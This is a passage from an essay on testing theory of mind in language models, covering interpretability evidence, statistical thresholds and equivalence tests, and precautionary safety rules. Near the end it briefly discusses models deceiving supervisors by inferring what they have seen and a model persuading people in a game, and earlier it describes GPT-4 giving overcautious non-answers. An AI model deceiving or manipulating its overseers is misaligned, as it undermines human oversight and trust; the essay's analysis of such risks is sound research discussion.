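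Other researchers dispute that this region is specialised for thinking about minds. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, found that the region on the right side also responded when an arrow misled people about where an asterisk would appear. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, repeated the comparison at higher resolution and found two neighbouring areas with little overlap and peaks 6 to 10 millimetres apart. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, proposed that photograph stories demand more working memory, and that demand is known to reduce activity in this region. If so, the difference in activity between the two kinds of story might have nothing to do with minds.

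Even if Callejas and colleagues are right, we would still say that people understand each other's beliefs, so genuine theory of mind can't require dedicated machinery. If a model infers what Alice believes and uses that to predict her actions, it tracks her belief, even if the same attention heads also handle photographs.

Shared machinery matters more for the claim that a model tracks beliefs the way people do. Sahin and colleagues cite evidence that activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflects what somebody believes but not whether the belief is true. Qwen's divergence heads seem to do nearly the opposite. The comparison is loose, though, because a scanner measures a region's activity, while patching measures a head's effect on the answer. People may also use much of the same machinery for beliefs and photographs elsewhere in the brain.

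A more serious concern is that the task requires only a small part of theory of mind. A model can answer the question about the truck by treating Alice much like an outdated photograph, without considering what she wants or how she will act, so the answer is weak evidence that it can combine her beliefs with her desires. The stories also never require the model to keep two people's outdated beliefs apart. Sahin and colleagues suggest testing this with stories in which Alice and Bob believe different things.

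### Why finding a belief is not enough

Other researchers look for beliefs with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict something from a model's activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that probes could predict both what a character believed and what was true. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues probed models of different sizes and added control tasks to rule out confounds.

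A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, the probe may be detecting a trace of the word "believes" that has no effect on the answer.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts of the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A probe on the activations at the colour words could tell with 100% accuracy whether a colour belonged to the belief or to reality. They then found the part of those activations that controls which colour the model names when asked what Anna thinks. Changing it affected answers about reality almost as strongly (89–95% of the full effect). So this part stores a colour, but it doesn't determine whether the model reports Anna's belief or the truth.

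That choice depends on activations at the end of the question. When the researchers copied the relevant part of these activations from a prompt about another object, the model switched between Anna's colour and the real one every time and never named the other object's colour. Removing the part for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses these activations than a probe can provide. The result also resembles the one for Qwen, in that one part of the process holds the possible answers and another selects between them.

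Steering can show that activations influence answers, but the results must be interpreted carefully. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) ran models on negotiations and inserted the activations from one layer into a second copy of the same model, which then answered questions about what each negotiator believed, wanted and intended. With activations from layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, the second copy identified the two negotiators' desires correctly 41% and 37% of the time. With activations from layer 24, accuracy fell to 2% and 8%.

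Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers. A more likely explanation is that early layers still contain most of the original text, so the second copy can infer the answer itself. Even layer 0 gave 37% and 35%.

They then trained small additions to the early layers so that the second copy would answer more accurately. Human judges rated the theory of mind in Llama's negotiation replies at 0.485 out of 1 after this training, up from 0.165. This is a promising way to build a better negotiator. But the training used the correct mental states as labels, so the improvement doesn't show that the original model already had this information but failed to use it.

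In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) used steering to raise Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on 1,000 BigToM stories from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes detected more emotion-related activity afterwards, and Chulo and Joshi concluded that emotional understanding had produced the improvement. But steering could have caused the two changes separately. They could test this by blocking the emotion-related activity and seeing whether the improvement disappeared. BigToM questions usually offer two answers, and if these did, both scores are below the 50% expected by chance.

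### Small models and short stories

Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that three plots and two models are a narrow basis for general conclusions. They used only Qwen for steering and for comparing the fingerprints of beliefs with those of code. They didn't test beliefs about beliefs, or characters who change their minds more than once.

Their belief and photograph stories also always mention the out-of-date answer first, so the heads might signal "use the earlier value" rather than "this belief is out of date". When the researchers checked this with code, the heads still affected the answer when it came at the same position in both programs, but the old value still came before the new one. In another test, the heads' outputs distinguished copied lists from renamed ones beyond what a change in the requested item could explain, although this association was modest (0.28). A more direct test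 would use a story that gives the truck's present location before saying where Alice saw it.

Patching requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can't use it on the leading commercial models. The results may also have little bearing on agents that reason in writing, because the model was instructed to reply with only the answer. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a study of abstract reasoning about images, disabling three heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. With those heads still disabled, the model got every answer right when it could write out its reasoning first.

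## What does a strict standard miss, and what does that cost?

Anyone who had tested that Gemma model only on its direct answers would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't do the task. A strict standard produces more of these false negatives.

Suppose a test has 50 independent questions about what characters believe, each with two possible answers, and a model's true accuracy is 65%. At a one-sided threshold of 0.05, the pass mark is 32, because a model that guesses scores at least 32 about 3% of the time and at least 31 about 6% of the time. At 0.005, the pass mark is 35. The model reaches 32 in 62% of such tests but 35 in only 28%, so the stricter threshold cuts the test's power by more than half.

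In return, a pass becomes more trustworthy. If *π* is the share of models that have the ability and *α* is the chance that a guessing model passes, then

*P(ability | pass) = power × π / (power × π + α × (1 − π))*

If one model in ten has an accuracy of 65% and the rest guess, 1,000 models give these results:

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the ability that pass | 62 | 28 |
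| Models with the ability that fail | 38 | 72 |
| Guessing models that pass | 29 | 3 |
| Chance that a model that passes has the ability | 68% | 90% |
| Chance that a model that fails has the ability | 4% | 7% |

Failing the stricter test says very little about a model. Its chance of having the ability was 10% beforehand and is still 7% afterwards.

The 68% and 90% are averages over all passing scores. A model that gets exactly 32 right has only a 44% chance of having the ability, and one that gets exactly 35 right has an 84% chance. Colquhoun (2017) makes the same point about p-values in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*. Even a result of exactly *p* = 0.001 in a well-powered study leaves an 8% risk of a false positive if only one effect in ten is real. Researchers should therefore publish the score, not just whether the model passed.

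Adding questions makes the trade-off much easier:

| Independent questions | Pass mark at 0.005 | Power | Chance that a pass is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 28% | 90% |
| 100 | 64 | 63% | 95% |
| 200 | 119 | 95% | 96% |

The strict test has as much power with 100 questions as the lenient one had with 50. Lakens and colleagues report that a one-sided test usually needs 88% more data to keep 80% power at the stricter threshold. Researchers who test language models can usually get that data by writing new scenarios.

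Small tests also make positive results less reliable. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* gives an example in which one hypothesis in ten is true and the significance threshold is 0.05. Cutting the power from 80% to 30% then lowers the chance that a positive result is correct from 64% to 40%.

Requiring a model to pass several controls reduces statistical power, just as a strict threshold does. If a model that tracks beliefs has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent controls, it will pass all four only 41% of the time. A researcher who requires success on every control needs to make each one large enough that a capable model will almost certainly pass.

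### The curtains

In one case from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, the wording of the question caused the problem, so more questions would not have helped. In the story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible, the kind of blunder psychologists call a faux pas. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no.

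GPT-4 did much worse than people on these stories, although it recognised that the other person would be hurt. Nearly all the wrong answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of 349 replies were that the speaker did know.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: GPT-4 might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, thought of several possibilities without ranking them, or found the most likely one but been too cautious to commit to it. To tell these apart, they asked GPT-4 whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time, as the third explanation predicts.

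But "didn't know" was the right answer to every story, so a model that always assumes ignorance would also have scored perfectly. Llama 2 70B may have done this, because it beat people on the original faux pas test but did worse than them on irony, hints and several other kinds of story. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that the speaker did know, or neither.

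GPT-4's answers, like those of 900 people, shifted towards "knew" when the remark suggested knowledge and towards "didn't know" when it suggested ignorance. Llama 2's answers also shifted towards "didn't know", but did not shift significantly towards "knew" (*p* = 0.18). The original test apparently missed GPT-4's ability and may have overestimated Llama 2's.

GPT-4's cautious answers may not have been wrong, since the story doesn't state what Lisa knew. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee agreed with GPT-4 about another story, in which it was unclear whether a man knew that a pie was an apple pie. The researchers replaced that story as their published example with the curtains story. Human answers were correct 78% of the time on the pie story and 92% of the time on the curtains story.

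A second referee objected that excessive caution should also have made GPT-4 fail at understanding hints, because those questions require going beyond the text too. The researchers replied that questions about hints invite speculation, whereas the faux pas question requires committing to an answer. They suspect that GPT-4 is cautious because OpenAI tried to stop its models from making things up. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments tested neither directly.

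The reworded question also cues the model that Lisa's knowledge matters, so the result is good evidence that GPT-4 could make the inference, but not that an agent based on it would do so without that cue.

### Demands that have nothing to do with minds

Psychologists use the term "auxiliary task demand" for a difficulty that is irrelevant to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands affect weaker models more. They gave 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, easier and harder versions of the same tasks. For example, in the harder version of one task they asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and in the easier version they checked which sentence it gave the higher probability. They also compared having models write an answer with having them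 choose one from a list.

Models generally did better with the easier format, and the gap between formats tended to be smaller for larger models. It shrank significantly for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions that tempt people into an intuitive wrong answer. In one model tested at ten points during its training, the easier format also revealed abilities earlier. The size at which an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on the test's format.

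Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that lacks the tested ability can still pick the right answer from a list by luck but will almost never write it, so guessing alone could produce a larger gap in weak models. Guessing can't explain the grammar results, because chance is 50% in both formats, but their p-value was 0.046, which would not be significant after a Holm correction for four tasks. The clearest result is for word prediction, which is what the models were trained to do.

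Hu and Frank's findings give a reason to read probabilities directly, as Trott and colleagues did, when a small model fails a false-belief task, although Hu and Frank didn't test theory of mind themselves. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly point out that a model without further training may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability.

Comparisons with people can also hide a model's abilities when the people are better prepared for the test. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

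Millière and Rathkopf list two other obstacles. One is a limit on how much a model can compute before it answers, which explains why written reasoning helped so much in Ackerman's game. The other is interference between two processes inside the model. For example, small networks trained on a kind of arithmetic can learn a general method while the answers they memorised earlier still disrupt it.

Interference could also explain why models fail Ullman's altered stories. A model might have a general way of tracking beliefs that a memorised Sally-Anne script overrides whenever the story looks familiar. Nobody seems to have shown this. If it were true, the model should do better on a transparent-container story that looks nothing like the Sally-Anne task.

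A determined defender can find such an explanation for every failure, much as a critic can always attribute success to some behaviour rule. Millière and Rathkopf offer a useful restriction: the obstacle must make performance worse and be conceptually independent of the ability. Answering in a particular format is independent of understanding beliefs. Understanding what people can see is much less so, because the second referee pointed out that the original Sally-Anne story requires it too. A defender should also have to remove the obstacle and show that the score recovers, as Strachan and colleagues did.

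### When does a low score show absence?

If a model gets 26 out of 50 questions right, its score does not differ significantly from guessing. But a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 26 or lower about 16% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a modest ability. A score of 156 out of 300 is also 52%, but a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low only 0.3% of the time, so it is reasonable to conclude that the model's true accuracy is below 60%.

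The second conclusion comes from an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher decides how large an effect would have to be to matter, then assumes that an effect of that size exists and tries to reject the assumption. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends the standard version for comparing two groups, called two one-sided tests.

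Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model does as well as people and decides that a gap of less than five percentage points is unimportant. The researcher has to reject two hypotheses in separate tests: that the model is at least five points worse, and that it is at least five points better. Both are rejected at a threshold of 0.05 if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5. To show that a model lacks an ability, a researcher needs only the upper limit of the confidence interval.

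There are four possible outcomes when researchers run both an ordinary test and an equivalence test:

| | Large effects ruled out | Large effects not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Differs significantly from zero | A real but unimportant effect | An effect that may be important |
| Does not differ significantly | No effect big enough to matter | Inconclusive |

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal. Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

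The finding about Llama 2 has the same weakness. Strachan and colleagues report that the model did not distinguish remarks that implied knowledge from neutral ones, but the evidence is a p-value of 0.18 and a Bayes factor that favours "no difference" by less than two to one. Llama 2 may well have been biased towards attributing ignorance, but an equivalence test would have shown whether the data could rule out a useful amount of sensitivity to that difference.

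Ruling out small effects takes a lot of data. Lakens calculates that a comparison of two groups with 80% power needs 70 participants per group to rule out a difference of half a standard deviation, and 1,713 per group to rule out a tenth of a standard deviation. If the model is guessing on the two-choice test, ruling out an accuracy of 60% takes about 150 questions, and ruling out 55% takes more than 600.

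Even then, the equivalence test applies only to the score. GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on the original faux pas questions, and more stories in that format would not have revealed what the reworded question did. A convincing claim that a model lacks the ability needs both a narrow interval around chance and a positive control, such as factual questions in the same format that the model answers well.

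Researchers should also decide in advance how large an effect must be to count as large, since they can "rule out" almost any ability by setting that limit high enough. Tomek and colleagues offer no universal rule for setting the limit, partly because it depends on the consequences of acting on the result.

### Which mistake would be worse?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that whenever scientists accept a hypothesis, they have to consider how bad it would be to be wrong. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on the consequences of a mistake. In Rudner's example, it is reasonable to demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

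In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 prevents about 26 false positives per 1,000 models but causes about 34 more false negatives. The stricter threshold is therefore better only if a false positive does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a false negative. If half of the models had the ability instead of one in ten, a false positive would have to do about 12 times as much harm.

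Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, worked this out more generally by assigning a value to each kind of correct and incorrect result and assuming a fixed total number of participants. For the values they tried, a threshold of 0.005 was better when fewer than about 10% of the tested hypotheses were true, and 0.05 was better when more than about 40% were. In between, the better threshold depended heavily on how harmful a false positive was assumed to be. They complain that people who recommend a threshold almost never state these quantities.

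Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. This is good advice where feasible, and another reason to publish scores. But Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists face similar choices long before the final verdict, such as when they classify ambiguous evidence. On the faux pas test, somebody had to decide whether "there isn't enough information" counts as a failure, and that decision largely determined GPT-4's score.

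The consequences of a wrong conclusion affect how much evidence is enough, but they are not evidence about whether a model has theory of mind. For example, the fact that manipulation by an AI system would be terrible does not make it more likely that GPT-4 tracks beliefs.

### The costs of claiming too much and too little

Claiming too much can lead people to rely on a system that doesn't understand them. Someone might confide in a chatbot after reading that it has the social understanding of an adult, and get bad advice when their situation is unusual. A company might let an agent decide what colleagues need to be told. Other researchers may waste years trying to explain an ability the system doesn't have.

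The drawbacks of claiming too little are less familiar. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) warned that researchers who downplay what language models can do lose credibility with the people they most need to persuade. A company that sees a system working well for its purposes has little reason to listen to critics who insist that the system understands nothing, and it may then also ignore their accurate warnings about harm.

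Bowman also found that researchers keep citing a model's failures after better models have replaced it. They still cited a 2017 paper on misleading reading-comprehension questions as evidence about current systems, although models from 2019 had halved the error rate. In a sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference, none analysed a model released after summer 2019. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state which model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

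By this rule, anyone who cites the failures on Ullman's altered stories should add that the model dates from 2022.

Underclaiming may also leave people unprepared for deception. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews reports of deceptive behaviour by models and connects them with psychologists' tests of theory of mind. The two are related because deliberately deceiving somebody means trying to give them a false belief. An agent that can work out what its supervisor has seen is better placed to hide something from them. If researchers dismiss this ability because an agent narrowly missed a strict threshold, developers may not monitor for it.

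### Acting when an ability can't be ruled out

Some safety rules already deal with this problem by requiring developers to prepare for capabilities they have not established. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the possibility, which it had been able to do for earlier models. The safeguards included better protection against theft of the model and filters for a narrow range of dangerous requests.

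Benjamin and colleagues make a similar distinction about their proposed significance threshold of 0.005, which they say is about "standards of evidence, not standards for policy action". Theory-of-mind testing could use a separate rule for each. Researchers would claim that a model has the ability only if its score is significantly above chance at 0.005 and the result holds up under the controls. Developers would take precautions unless the score rules out an ability large enough to be dangerous.

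Suppose that an accuracy of 65% would be enough to cause concern, and that developers rule it out only if a model with that accuracy would score so low less than 5% of the time. The 50-question test then works like this:

| Score | Assert the ability? | Take precautions? | Share of guessing models | Share of models with 65% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 or fewer | No | No | 66% | 4% |
| 27 to 34 | No | Yes | 33% | 68% |
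| 35 or more | Yes | Yes | 0.3% | 28% |

People can reasonably take precautions against an ability without asserting that a model has it, just as they carry an umbrella on a day when it probably won't rain. A model that fails the strict test in the first example still has a 7% chance of having the ability. A precaution that removes the danger is worth taking if its downsides amount to less than 7% of the harm the ability would cause.

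A more serious objection is that the precautionary rule raises false alarms, in this case for a third of the models that only guess. Unnecessary precautions can be expensive, especially if they keep a useful tutor or translator off the market. Testing with 200 questions helps a great deal, because a score of 119 or more is enough to assert the ability and 118 or fewer is enough to rule out an accuracy of 65%, so no score falls in the middle row. Developers can also match the precaution to the evidence by logging an agent's messages when the result is uncertain and restricting what it can do only when the evidence is stronger.

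The precautions can end if the rule names a task, a level of performance and a test, because an equivalence test can then exclude that level. If the rule is instead "prove that the model has no theory of mind", critics could also object, rightly, that the precautions would never end, because no ability can be ruled out completely.

Developers also have an incentive to test carelessly when ruling out an ability, because careless testing produces low scores and low scores let them skip the precautions. A developer who wants to rule out an ability should therefore make the test as easy as possible for a capable model to pass, with clear instructions, examples, room to reason in writing and several attempts at finding a good prompt, whereas a researcher who wants to assert one should make the test hard to pass by luck or by a shortcut. Outside testers would make the developer's result more believable.

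Companies may also use whichever standard suits them. A company could tell regulators that nobody has established that its model understands people, while advertising it to customers as a companion that does. Its public statements should make clear whether it is claiming that the model has this ability or only that it can't rule the ability out. Otherwise, readers may mistake a precautionary statement for the announcement of a discovery.

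The strongest objection is that precautions shouldn't be tied to theory of mind. The weapons rule concerns a specific kind of harm, whereas working out what people believe is mostly useful and harmless. A model may also be dangerous without theory of mind. In the persuasion game, o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing, so a developer that had ruled out theory of mind in o3 would have been wrong to conclude that it couldn't persuade anyone. Precautions against manipulation should depend mainly on tests of manipulation, though tests of theory of mind can help predict the new situations in which manipulation might appear.
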